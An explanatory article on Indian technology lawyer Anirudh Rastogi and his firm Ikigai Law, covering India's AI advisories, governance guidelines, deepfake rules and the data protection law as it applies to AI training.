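# Anirudh Rastogi on AI regulation and Indian technology law

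## Anirudh Rastogi, Ikigai Law and the legal background

Anirudh Rastogi is an Indian technology lawyer and the founder and managing partner of Ikigai Law. The law and public policy firm, headquartered in New Delhi, advises technology companies, their investors and several government bodies. It also publishes regularly on the rules that some of these clients must follow and others help write. Much of its recent writing covers disputes over how far the government may control AI models and online platforms, what companies may do with personal data, and whether developers may train AI systems on copyrighted work without the owners' permission. Rastogi has put little on record about AI regulation under his own name, so most of the firm's positions on it come from colleagues or unsigned articles.

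### Career and textbook

Rastogi is a graduate of Harvard Law School and can practise in India and New York, according to the biography that the podcast One Take Show published with his appearance. It also lists visiting teaching posts at National Law University Delhi and the Indian Institute of Management in Indore. Neither that biography nor *Anirudh Rastogi*, his contributor page at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank, lists an Indian law school.

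The firm has two starting dates in print. The legal publisher Law.asia has a directory entry that puts its establishment in 2012. But in a press release of September 2018, Ikigai Law's *TRA Managing Partner Rastogi Rebrands Tech Law and Policy Practice to 'Ikigai'* (2018), the firm announced that Rastogi, until then managing partner of TRA Law, had launched Ikigai Law. A profile from the same year, siliconindia's *Ikigai Law* (2018), calls the firm "formerly TRA Law". The dates fit together if 2012 is the founding of TRA Law and 2018 the change of name, and the word "rebrands" in the firm's own headline supports that reading. (The release also settles a smaller point. ORF dates Rastogi's Achiever of the Year award from the magazine BusinessWorld to 2019, but the firm was already citing it in 2018, as an award for 2017.)

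In 2018 Rastogi had a team of 14 lawyers, who worked mostly in fields where the law had not caught up with the business. They had helped set up a cryptocurrency exchange, advised on a launch contract for a private spacecraft and contributed to India's drone guidelines. They were also representing four crypto exchanges in the Supreme Court against the central bank's ban on banking services for the industry, a case the exchanges won in 2020. In the release, Ikigai Law reported Rastogi's view that public policy is "one part law and two part communication" and that representing a client well takes skill in both.

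In 2014 LexisNexis published Rastogi's textbook *Cyber Law-Law of Information Technology and Internet*. It centres on the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on electronic records, online offences and platforms. According to the bookseller Deccan Law House, it also covers jurisdiction, cybercrime, online intellectual property, electronic contracts, electronic evidence and intermediary liability. Intermediary liability concerns when a person or company that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for others, such as a social network or a hosting service, is legally responsible for what those others have written. The book also discusses state surveillance, virtual currencies, cloud computing and the regulation of social media, which were fairly new subjects for Indian textbooks at the time. According to Bharat Law House's listing, it is intended for practising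 lawyers, policy makers and students.

Both booksellers describe the book's topics but not its conclusions. Their descriptions are good evidence that Rastogi was working on platform liability and surveillance a decade before the AI disputes, but they don't show which side he took. The book's account of the law is also out of date, because India adopted its current platform rules in 2021 and its data protection statute in 2023.

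Rastogi's clearest statement on AI under his own name concerns software his firm uses. Ikigai Law uses Lucio, an AI platform for analysing legal documents. In the vendor's undated announcement, *Ikigai Law Pioneers AI Integration to Redefine Legal and Regulatory Practice*, he said the tool was not about replacing human expertise but about "amplifying our capacity to decode regulatory complexity" and giving clients strategic foresight. This is a customer endorsement published by the seller, with no figures on time saved or errors made. It doesn't address how AI should be regulated, and his support for legal software reveals little about his view of the government's AI rules.

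### How the firm takes part in policy

Ikigai Law calls itself the first law firm with a policy practice devoted exclusively to technology and innovation. The claim comes from Chambers' *Ikigai Law* (2025), a profile in the legal directory Chambers and Partners for which the firm supplied the text. The firm says its policy team follows a proposal as it develops, works out how it would affect a client's business, and helps the client settle on a position and argue it to decision-makers. It adds that clients can "drive the conversation through thought leadership and outreach" as well as respond to government proposals. Thought leadership usually takes the form of articles and public events, so the firm's own articles may be part of this work.

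One ordinary channel is the consultation, in which a ministry publishes a draft and companies and associations send comments by a set date. In 2018 Rastogi and Nehaa Chaudhari, who led the policy team, were gathering industry views on the draft data protection bill to submit to the government. Evidence of similar work on AI is more limited. Ikigai Law's newsletter *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026) is devoted to the firm's own activities in January 2026, most of them on AI. It covers reports, roundtables, workshops and a handbook, but no consultation response from the firm. One may exist elsewhere, possibly under another name. The firm also advises industry associations and helps their members find common ground, and a paper from that work would normally go to the ministry as the association's.

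In January 2026, Ikigai Law released a memorandum from Project BUILD for "National, Regional and Inter-Governmental Officials". This is the closest thing to an AI submission with a date and an addressee, though neither the memorandum nor the developer toolkit released with it replied to a draft rule. Project BUILD was a two-year study of inclusive AI in healthcare that the firm led with NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad and the University of Melbourne, on a grant from Australia's foreign ministry.

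Ikigai Law comments on the AI policy of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and has also helped to prepare a report meant to inform that policy. MeitY makes most of the rules for online platforms and AI. The firm was the implementing partner when UNESCO and MeitY's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, used UNESCO's method to assess how ready India is for AI. A government press release, PIB (2025), describes the last of five consultations, held in New Delhi on 3 June 2025 after earlier sessions there and in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Guwahati. The firm put the total number of participants at more than 650. UNESCO and MeitY launched the report in February 2026 alongside the AI summit in New Delhi, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. The firm says the report covers legal, social, scientific, economic and technical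 readiness and makes recommendations.

Most of what the firm publishes is less official. Law.asia's directory entry says the firm's blog has more than 350 articles. The firm's newsletter, TechTicker, normally comes out monthly and combines one long item with short notes on ministries, Parliament and the courts. Ikigai Law's *The DPDP Rules Have Landed* (2025) covered the new data protection rules in TechTicker, and Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025), published separately, covered the government's copyright proposals. TechTicker is chatty and often ends an item with an open question where a legal opinion would give an answer, so it is more useful for seeing what the firm noticed and worried about than for establishing its position.

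Ikigai Law also publishes reports on roundtables, such as *A Roundtable On AI* (2024), which covers a discussion with start-ups and investors. The opinions in these reports belong to the guests unless the firm adopts them. The firm held three roundtables on inclusive AI with Meta, and a symposium on AI agents with Microsoft, the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore and a group called A4I. It also wrote a privacy handbook for AI developers with the German development agency GIZ, the industry association NASSCOM and the Data Security Council of India.

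Rastogi's colleagues usually speak for the firm in the press. When MeitY shortened the deadlines for removing online content in February 2026, newspapers and news sites quoted Aman Taneja, Rahil Chatterjee and Rutuja Pol, but not Rastogi, according to the list of media mentions in Ikigai Law's *Tech Ticker Edition 75* (2026). This matches the division of work in Legal 500's entry, *Ikigai Law*, in which Taneja handles online content, Pol government affairs and Sreenidhi Srinivasan data protection, while Rastogi advises social media, gaming and technology companies more generally. His highest Chambers ranking is in financial technology, and he often writes and speaks about sustainability, according to ORF's biography.

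### The clients

The client list in the firm's Chambers profile includes both MeitY and Microsoft, along with UNESCO, the British High Commission, the government of Tamil Nadu, the food delivery company Swiggy, the payments company Razorpay, the crypto exchange CoinDCX and the electronics makers Panasonic and NEC. A second list, in Chambers' *TMT* ranking for India, adds the government of Andhra Pradesh. The firm supplied both lists, and neither gives dates or describes what it did for each client. Chambers does describe the work for one other client, Peak XV Partners, a venture capital investor that Ikigai Law advised on how AI regulation across South East Asia would affect its investments.

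These clients' interests differ. MeitY writes rules that Microsoft has to follow, and an investor like Peak XV wants to know what those rules will cost the companies it owns shares in. A firm that depended only on large platforms would have a reason to criticise every new duty, while one that depended only on the ministry would have a reason to hold back. Ikigai Law has both sorts of client, so readers can't predict what it will write from the client list alone. The list also isn't evidence that any client shaped a particular article.

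Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Issue 73* (2026) reported that NASSCOM and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for large software companies, opposed a government plan to make AI developers pay for copyrighted training material. It did not mention the firm's relationship with either group, though the next issue announced the handbook with NASSCOM and a summit event organised with BSA. Issue 73 did report the worries of publishers and other creators, and it called the plan one of the first serious attempts by a government to deal with the problem, which an opponent would be unlikely to do. Readers can rely on the firm's articles for what a rule contains and when it takes effect, since they can check both against the official text. Predictions that a rule will burden business or hold back innovation need more care, because some of the firm's clients would want to make the same arguments.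 For those, it helps to find evidence from someone with no client in the matter.

### Acts, rules, safe harbour and advisories

An Act of Parliament usually leaves details to the government, which fills them in by making rules. These rules bind people only so far as the Act gives the power to make them, and someone who thinks a ministry has exceeded that power can ask a court to strike the rule down. For online platforms, the Act is the IT Act, and the rules under it are the IT Rules, which date from 2021 and which MeitY has amended several times since. The ministry can amend the rules without the parliamentary vote needed to change the Act, which is much of the reason Indian platform regulation moves so fast.

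The best-known provision of the IT Act is section 79, the safe harbour. It protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, provided the intermediary meets certain duties, many of which are in the IT Rules.

Suppose a user of a social network falsely writes that a baker in Pune puts spoiled meat in the pies. The baker can sue the user for defamation. The network only stored the post and showed it to others, so section 79 protects it from the baker's claim as long as it meets its duties. It does not have to check every post for truth before publication.

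The baker wants the post removed and would normally begin with the network's complaints procedure. The Delhi High Court has held that people who want an urgent removal must use the procedure in the IT Rules before they come to court, as Ikigai Law noted in its report on a case about an actor's image. If the network refuses, the baker can ask a judge for an order. Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment* explains that an intermediary's duty to remove unlawful material arises when it has "actual knowledge" of the material through a court order or a government notification. An email from the baker does not give the network that knowledge. Once the order arrives, the general time limit for removal is three hours, which has applied since 20 February 2026.

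If the network leaves the post up after that, it risks losing its protection under section 79. If that happens, the baker must still prove that the post was defamatory and that the network is legally responsible for it, but the network has to defend itself on those points instead of simply relying on section 79. The sums may be small for one bakery, but a large platform carries an enormous number of posts and will go to some trouble to avoid defending them one at a time.

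This also helps to explain the odd standing of the advisory, a notice in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, says that advisories are not binding under Indian law but show how the government is thinking. *India's nimble AI approach*, from the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore, describes a practical problem with the advisory on AI models that MeitY issued in March 2024. Because the advisory was not legislation and did not directly refer to any existing law, a company could not tell what would happen if it ignored the notice.

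Other advisories stay closer to the rules. Around the end of 2025, MeitY told intermediaries to be stricter about obscene and other unlawful content. The firm's newsletter described this as a reminder of existing duties, but the ministry warned that companies that failed to comply could lose their safe harbour and face prosecution. Such a warning has force because the duties are already law. When an advisory asks for something that neither the Act nor the rules require, the ministry has a much weaker legal basis for enforcing it, though a company that needs the ministry's goodwill may comply anyway.

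## The March 2024 advisory on AI models and later platform rules

On 1 March 2024 MeitY told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users in India. No Indian law at the time required a licence to release an AI model. The two-page notice, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), came seven weeks before voting began in a general election.

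Besides getting permission, a platform had to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and MeitY suggested using a pop-up to inform users. If its software could produce deepfakes or misinformation, the platform had to mark the results with a label or permanent metadata (identifying data embedded in the file) showing their origin. It also had to keep its systems free of bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections. MeitY wanted every intermediary to comply immediately and report within 15 days.

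The ministry did not define "unreliable". Every large language model makes mistakes, so on a literal reading every chatbot in India needed permission. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, a commentary for the law firm PSA, pointed out that India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was reliable. The ministry had not described how to apply for permission either.

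### The government's reasons and the start-up exemption

In the notice, MeitY said it was acting because platforms were failing to carry out their existing duties under the IT Rules. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, linked the notice to the coming election and to an answer Google's Gemini chatbot had given when a journalist asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 4 March the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued that companies must train their models properly to protect citizens and India's democracy, according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*.

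Faked videos of candidates were a reasonable concern before an election, and the labelling clause addressed them directly. The permission clause looks more like a response to the Gemini episode, because it would have done little to stop a forger using software already in circulation.

Start-ups protested at once. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that only large platforms needed permission, as Lokmat Times' *Advisory on need for permission for AI deployment not applicable to startups* (2024) reported. Vaishnaw also exempted start-ups, along with some platforms in fields such as healthcare and farming. But MeitY had addressed the notice to all intermediaries and platforms, and the ministers did not amend it. Chandrasekhar had replied on X, and Tripathy noted that such posts show what the regulator intends but have no statutory effect.

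### The Bengaluru roundtable

Ikigai Law held its roundtable in Bengaluru on 5 March, the day after the ministers spoke. The 20 participants were start-up founders and heads of AI, venture capital investors, company lawyers and policy advisers. The firm's unsigned report gives their opinions without naming them. Everyone agreed that the advisory was a knee-jerk response.

The ministers' clarifications had not reassured them. Lawyers at the event said the exemption was ambiguous, because a "unicorn" (a start-up valued at over a billion dollars) might also count as a large platform. Some participants questioned the advisory's legal basis and asked what the penalty for ignoring it could be.

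Speakers favoured graded regulation, with duties that depend on a system's risk or harm, and thought AI harms would be easier to classify than harms from the misuse of data. Founders complained that companies unlikely to hurt anyone still had to meet expensive obligations. Several participants nonetheless wanted more detail from the government, through objective standards and certifications with checklists. The investors valued what the report calls "baseline certainty", since a basic level of regulation helps them decide where to invest.

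Participants disagreed about a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would draw up safety parameters and share them with the government. Supporters thought it could build trust. Others doubted that it would achieve much in practice and worried about competing interests among its members. One speaker proposed copying IN-SPACe, the government agency that regulates and promotes private space companies, with industry members serving limited terms.

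The start-ups, investors and advisers at the gathering were always likely to dislike a licensing rule, so their unanimous view means little by itself. Ikigai Law itself called the advisory "widely-criticised" but left the detailed objections to its guests. Rastogi does not appear to have commented publicly on the advisory, the later AI guidelines and deepfake rules, or the proposed Digital India Act.

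Others also questioned the ministry's legal authority. Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that MeitY has no power to issue such advisories. Tripathy was a little more cautious, writing that the permission requirement "arguably was an overreach" because nothing in the IT Act empowered the ministry to create a licensing system for AI. Other parts of the notice had a clearer legal basis because they repeated duties about unlawful content already in the IT Rules.

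### What the replacement changed

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, but kept the labels, the metadata and the duty to prevent bias. It also extended platforms' compliance duty beyond the IT Act and its rules. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), platforms now had to make sure the use of AI complied with all other laws in force as well.

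MeitY's revised advisory dropped the permission requirement for everyone, not only start-ups. AZB & Partners, a large Indian law firm, compared the two versions and found that the second still applied to all intermediaries and platforms and included none of the ministers' clarifications. Ikigai Law's report therefore misdescribes the text when it says that MeitY revised the advisory "to exempt startups among other things".

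The mistake may come from how the ministry circulated the document. An article on Mondaq repeated reports that MeitY had sent the revised version to eight large services, including Facebook, Google and ShareChat. The same article says those eight still needed approval for unreliable models, but AZB & Partners and the IAPP both contradict this. A start-up that relied on Ikigai Law's summary could have concluded that the labelling advice did not apply to it. The legal risk would have been small, since AZB & Partners considered the revised advisory non-binding and Vaishnaw had said the same of the first one.

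### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY set out a more considered approach in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws covered many of the risks. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code apply to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, and data protection law applies to a developer who trains a model on personal data.

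The Guidelines otherwise rely mostly on companies to voluntarily adopt codes of practice, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. A group of ministries and regulators coordinates policy with advice from an expert committee, and an AI Safety Institute does research and testing. Ikigai Law hosted a roundtable on the role of such an institute in late 2024, while MeitY was consulting on its design. The Guidelines carry no penalties, so a company that ignores them faces consequences only if it also breaks a law.

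The Bengaluru participants got much of what they had asked for. Nobody needs permission to release a model, and the Guidelines recommend grading liability by a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. They also call for a risk assessment framework suited to Indian conditions, which speakers at the roundtable had wanted. The investors got less, because existing law leaves some basic questions open, including whether a chatbot has safe harbour at all. Section 79 was written for companies that carry other people's content, whereas a chatbot produces its own. When members of Parliament asked about this in July 2026, the government gave developers little to plan around, answering that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026).

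Critics think the voluntary approach is too weak. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argued for an AI Act. Citing an international index on responsible AI, he wrote that soft law can set a direction but can't create binding rights or accountability. His main example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a computer system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials accepted the result, and no law required them to check it or explain it to her.

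The system belonged to the state of Telangana, so a code of practice for AI companies would not have helped her. Her case is a better argument for binding duties on government than for stricter rules on developers, and Pattanaik does complain that nearly all of India's AI measures are aimed at platforms and private companies. He also complains that a ministry acting alone can drop a requirement as easily as it imposed it, as MeitY did in March 2024.

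### Binding rules for deepfakes

MeitY had already decided that voluntary measures would not be enough for deepfakes. In October 2025, two weeks before publishing the Guidelines, it released draft amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information". It notified the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

The term covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer that appear real and show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for genuine. The draft was broader, covering any computer-made or altered information that reasonably appeared authentic, which might have included text. The final rules also exclude routine editing, improvements to accessibility, and documents and training materials made in good faith. Freshfields noted that the exclusion for documents and training materials doesn't apply if the result is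 a false document or false electronic record.

The best-known change concerns labels. The draft would have required a label covering at least 10 per cent of the picture, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. The final rules require only that the label be "prominent", Singh (2026) reported in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. By July 2026 the government was proposing to tighten this again by requiring labels to stay visible for the whole length of a video, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

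The final rules made the deadlines much shorter, which the draft had not proposed. Companies that commented on the draft therefore had no chance to object to the following changes, most of which apply to all unlawful content, not only deepfakes.

| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a complaint about intimate images, nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
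| Resolve a general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |
| Remind users of the rules | Yearly | Every three months |

### One video, from upload to removal

Suppose a man in Jaipur uses an AI service to make a video in which a headteacher appears to demand a bribe for a school place. If the service counts as an intermediary, it must take reasonable technical measures to stop people making unlawful material of this kind. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that intermediaries must block synthetic content that deceptively impersonates someone, so labelling the video would not make it acceptable. If the man instead runs a freely available model on his own computer, there is no service to stop him and probably no label or metadata in the file.

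He then uploads the video to a large social network. Networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. He says it is not. If the network's software detects the forgery, the network must keep the video off its service. An honest failure to detect it doesn't remove the network's safe harbour, but the network may lose that protection if it knowingly allows the video or fails to act on it.

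The headteacher sees the video that evening and complains to the network. Because the complaint concerns impersonation, the network has two hours to act. An ordinary complaint about a defamatory post would not set such a short deadline. If the network refuses, the headteacher can seek a court order, or an authorised official can send the network a notice. The network would have three hours to comply with either. Copies on other networks need separate complaints or orders, because a notice sent to one company does not reach the others.

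The man who uploaded the video may want to know why it was removed. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in December 2026 MeitY advised platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected, including the action taken and the alleged violation. That advice would not apply if the network had acted on the headteacher's complaint alone. It also excludes blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which the government uses for matters such as national security and public order.

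This gives the headteacher quick relief, but a network receives the same kind of complaint about satire and about genuine recordings that embarrass someone, and has the same two hours to tell them apart. Singh expected platforms to rely more on automated systems and to remove lawful parody and political commentary as a result. Rahul P., a research fellow at the National Law School in Bengaluru, warned that the rules could turn intermediaries into a "speech police". Platforms have an incentive to remove too much, because they risk their safe harbour if they wrongly keep a video up and very little if they wrongly remove it. These are predictions, and removal data would be needed to show how often this happens.

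Rule 2(1B), a new provision, makes clear that platforms do not lose safe harbour by voluntarily removing content. Previously, a company that searched for deepfakes on its own initiative risked looking like an editor and might have lost that protection. LiveLaw, a legal news site, gave the example of a company lawyer whose team has a working deepfake detector but whose outside counsel advises against switching it on.

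WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to using the IT Rules for this purpose at all. It told MeitY during the consultation that the rules are valid only within the limits of the IT Act, which is built around platforms that carry other people's content. WITNESS wanted a dedicated framework for AI. Its objection is a milder form of the argument about the March 2024 advisory, since the IT Rules are at least binding.

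### Making advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published draft amendments that would change the legal status of its advisories. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reported that a new rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, clarification, guideline or similar instruction from the ministry to keep safe harbour. MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature".

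SFLC.in, which provides legal support on digital rights, disagreed in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* rules. It pointed out that the government must lay rules before Parliament for 30 days, while an advisory needs no such step and may never become public. It warned that an advisory like the one on AI models would become binding if MeitY issued it after the change. According to ThePrint, the Internet Freedom Foundation argued that such instruments have no basis in the ministry's rule-making powers under the IT Act.

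SFLC.in's warning is right about most of the 2024 advisory but less clearly right about its most controversial part. The draft requires each instruction to name its legal basis and to be consistent with the Act and the rules. A demand for labels could probably meet that test, but a demand for permission to release a model would have difficulty because the Act gives no power to require it. However, a platform making this argument would have to disobey the instruction first and risk its safe harbour until a court decided, so many companies would prefer to apply for permission.

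In August an official said MeitY might notify this rule separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). MeitY does not appear to have done so by early December.

### From the Digital India Act to an AI law

In 2024 the government still expected to deal with AI in a Digital India Act. AZB & Partners said the act would regulate the development and use of AI, and that a consultation was likely that July. No draft appears to have followed, and the government has since turned its attention to a law specifically on AI.

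This change from the Guidelines took less than a year. In July 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, told reporters that existing rules had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". On 8 October Vaishnaw promised to release a consultation paper within a month, covering subjects including AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users, The New Indian Express reported in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

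Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper had still not appeared and that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI. Until Parliament passes a law, MeitY will continue to regulate AI through the IT Rules and advisories, and the extent of its powers will remain unsettled.

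## The data protection law and its effects on AI companies

India has no statute on AI, so a company that trains a model on information about people has to look to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) for rules. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but its main duties do not begin until 13 May 2027. MeitY added much of the detail in the DPDP Rules of November 2025.

### How the Act works

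Most of the duties fall on the "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A cloud host that only follows a fiduciary's instructions is a "data processor", and the fiduciary is responsible for what the processor does. The official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), defines personal data as any data about an individual who is identifiable from it or in relation to it. The Act applies to digital processing in India, and to processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, so a foreign chatbot company with Indian customers has to comply.

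To process personal data, a fiduciary needs either consent or one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses". Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear action. It covers only data necessary for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's illustrations, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can provide telemedicine without them. A person can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and in a dispute the company must prove that it gave notice and that the person agreed.

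The legitimate uses include medical emergencies, court orders, state benefits and some employment purposes. The most useful one for ordinary businesses covers data that a person volunteers for a particular purpose without objecting to its use. For example, if a customer asks a pharmacy to text a receipt, the pharmacy can do so without a separate consent form. The list has no general exception for a company's commercial interests, and it does not include product improvement.

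Fiduciaries must also secure the data, report breaches, and erase data when it has served its purpose or the person withdraws consent. They need a parent's verifiable consent to process the data of anyone under 18. Individuals can ask for a summary of their data, find out who else has received it, and demand its correction or erasure, though these rights cover only data they volunteered or consented to share. Complaints must go to the company first and then to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. Fines can reach ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), according to Outlook India's *Explained*.

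The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else was legally required to publish. If a blogger mentions her home town on social media, the Act does not protect that fact. This exemption matters a great deal to AI developers, who collect text from the open web in bulk and could not realistically ask each writer for consent.

### Rastogi on the 2018 bill

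Rastogi does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2023 Act or its Rules. His recorded remarks on data protection concern an earlier draft, the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018, which he discussed with start-up founders on 7 September 2018 at an event his firm held with Inc42.

Rastogi explained there that personal data includes much more than names and addresses. If a cab company knows that someone goes to a particular coffee shop every day, that record could identify a unique person and would count as personal data. The Act's definition is broad enough to cover such a record today.

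Rastogi also advised against pre-ticked "I agree" boxes. He preferred an empty box at the end of the privacy policy, so that users at least had to scroll through it. His advice against pre-ticked boxes still holds, because the Act requires a clear action. But the placement he preferred is out of date. The 2025 Rules require a consent notice to stand apart from other information, so a box at the bottom of a long policy would probably not be enough.

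Neither remark shows whether he thought the bill was good. Most of the complaints came from the founders, who objected mainly to the cost of keeping a copy of all personal data in India. His colleague Sreenidhi Srinivasan was more explicit about a later draft, from 2022. She called it "a much leaner law" and expected lower compliance costs for start-ups, Entrackr reported.

### Ikigai Law's reading of the Rules

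In an unsigned article, *A Closer Look At The DPDP Rules 2025* (2025), Ikigai Law welcomed the "much-needed clarity" of the final Rules and explained that the law would start in three stages. The dates below follow the official text.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The Board's legal existence and the procedure for appointing its members |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to act if one breaks its registration conditions |
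| 13 May 2027 | Nearly everything else, including consent, security, breach notices, individual rights and most exemptions |

Only one of the Board's powers, the one in the table, starts in the middle stage in November 2026, according to a note in the official text. Someone whose data leaks in December 2026 therefore cannot yet take the matter to the Board. The article is slightly wrong about this stage. It says the "powers of the DPB" (the Board) start then, and SFLC.in (2025) described the stage in much the same way.

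The firm points out that the Rules set no threshold of risk or harm for reporting a breach. The Act supports this reading, since it defines a breach to include any accidental disclosure or loss of access that compromises the data. A company must tell the Board and every affected person without delay, and send the Board a detailed report within 72 hours. If a support worker emails one customer's chat transcript to another customer, the company has the same reporting duties as if its whole database had been stolen.

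The Rules also added a minimum retention period that was not in the draft. All fiduciaries must keep personal data, traffic data and logs of their processing for at least a year, for purposes such as answering lawful government requests, and then erase them unless another law requires them to be kept longer. Large e-commerce, gaming and social media companies must also erase a user's data after three years of inactivity.

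Ikigai Law is most tentative about consent notices. The final Rules refer to "specified purpose(s)", and the firm took the optional plural to mean that "some degree of purpose bundling" may be permissible, so that one consent could cover several purposes. It added that practice would depend on guidance from the Board. The optional plural is weak evidence for this reading, and the Act still requires consent to be specific and unconditional, so a company would be safer listing its purposes together on one screen and letting people refuse each separately.

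### What happened in November 2026

The second stage began on schedule on 13 November, when Indian companies with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) became able to apply for registration as consent managers (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*). A consent manager is a company that lets people give, review and withdraw their consent to many other companies from one place. The provisions that let people use these services do not start until May 2027.

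Applications go to the Board, which has no members. MeitY advertised for a chairperson and four members in May but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

The May 2027 deadline has not moved, though MeitY proposed bringing part of it forward. Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* describes a January 2026 proposal that would have required "significant data fiduciaries", companies the government designates for extra duties, to comply by 13 November 2026. Limits on transfers abroad would have begun immediately. MeitY does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In September the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender and an obvious candidate for designation, still had until May 2027 but aimed to comply by December 2026, according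 to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). A government order covered in October by India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) dealt instead with data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities.

### Algorithms, research and transfers abroad

The Rules come closest to regulating AI directly in their duties for significant data fiduciaries. The government can designate a company as one on grounds that include the volume and sensitivity of its data and the risk to elections. The company must then assess its data protection risks and undergo an audit every year. It must also verify that its technical measures, including algorithmic software, are not likely to endanger people's rights.

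Ikigai Law observed that the Rules do not explain how to carry out this verification. It is also unclear which software they cover. They refer to software for hosting, displaying, modifying, publishing or sharing personal data, among similar operations. This describes a social network's recommendation system well, and a chatbot that states facts about named people probably "displays" personal data too. Training is not listed, so a company could argue that the duty begins only when it deploys a model.

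The research exemption could matter even more. The Act does not apply to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics if the fiduciary follows certain standards and does not use the data to make decisions about particular people. The Act does not define "research" or reserve the exemption for universities. An AI company might therefore argue that training a general model qualifies, since the purpose is to learn patterns in language, not to make decisions about the people in the data. If that argument succeeded, the exemption would cover much of the industry and the consent rules would have little effect. A regulator would have good reason to resist the argument when the product is commercial. The firm's article lists the safeguards but takes no position on commercial training.

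The Act allows personal data to be transferred abroad by default, unlike the 2018 bill. The government can restrict transfers to particular countries and set conditions on giving the data to foreign governments. On a committee's advice, it can also forbid significant data fiduciaries from sending certain categories of data abroad. The firm thought these powers left room for tighter limits later. If such a limit covered customers' messages, an Indian company that sends them to a model running in another country would have to rebuild its product.

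### Training a model on profiles and chats

Suppose a start-up in Kochi runs a chatbot that gives career advice. In June 2027, with the Act fully in force, it decides to train a new model on a million public professional profiles and two years of its customers' chats. Assume the research exemption does not apply.

The Act does not cover what people wrote in their own public profiles, so the start-up does not need their consent to use it. Copyright is a separate question. But the exemption depends on who made the information public. If a former colleague has posted that a woman left her job because of illness, the start-up needs a legal basis to use that information because she did not publish it herself. A program that collects whole pages will pick up both kinds of information and cannot easily tell them apart. The Act also does not specify what happens if she later deletes her profile.

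The chats are personal data if a customer is identifiable. Customers volunteered them to get career advice, so the start-up can use them to give that advice without asking for consent. Training is a different purpose and needs consent. The start-up must send customers a notice that describes the data, names training as a purpose, and explains how to withdraw consent and complain to the Board. Customers must be able to read the notice in English or any language in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. If some customers agreed to training before the Act took effect, the start-up can keep using their chats but must send them a notice as soon as practicable.

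Even then, a customer who writes about her manager cannot consent on the manager's behalf. In practice, a company can solve this by removing names and other identifying details before training, because the Act does not apply to text from which nobody can be identified.

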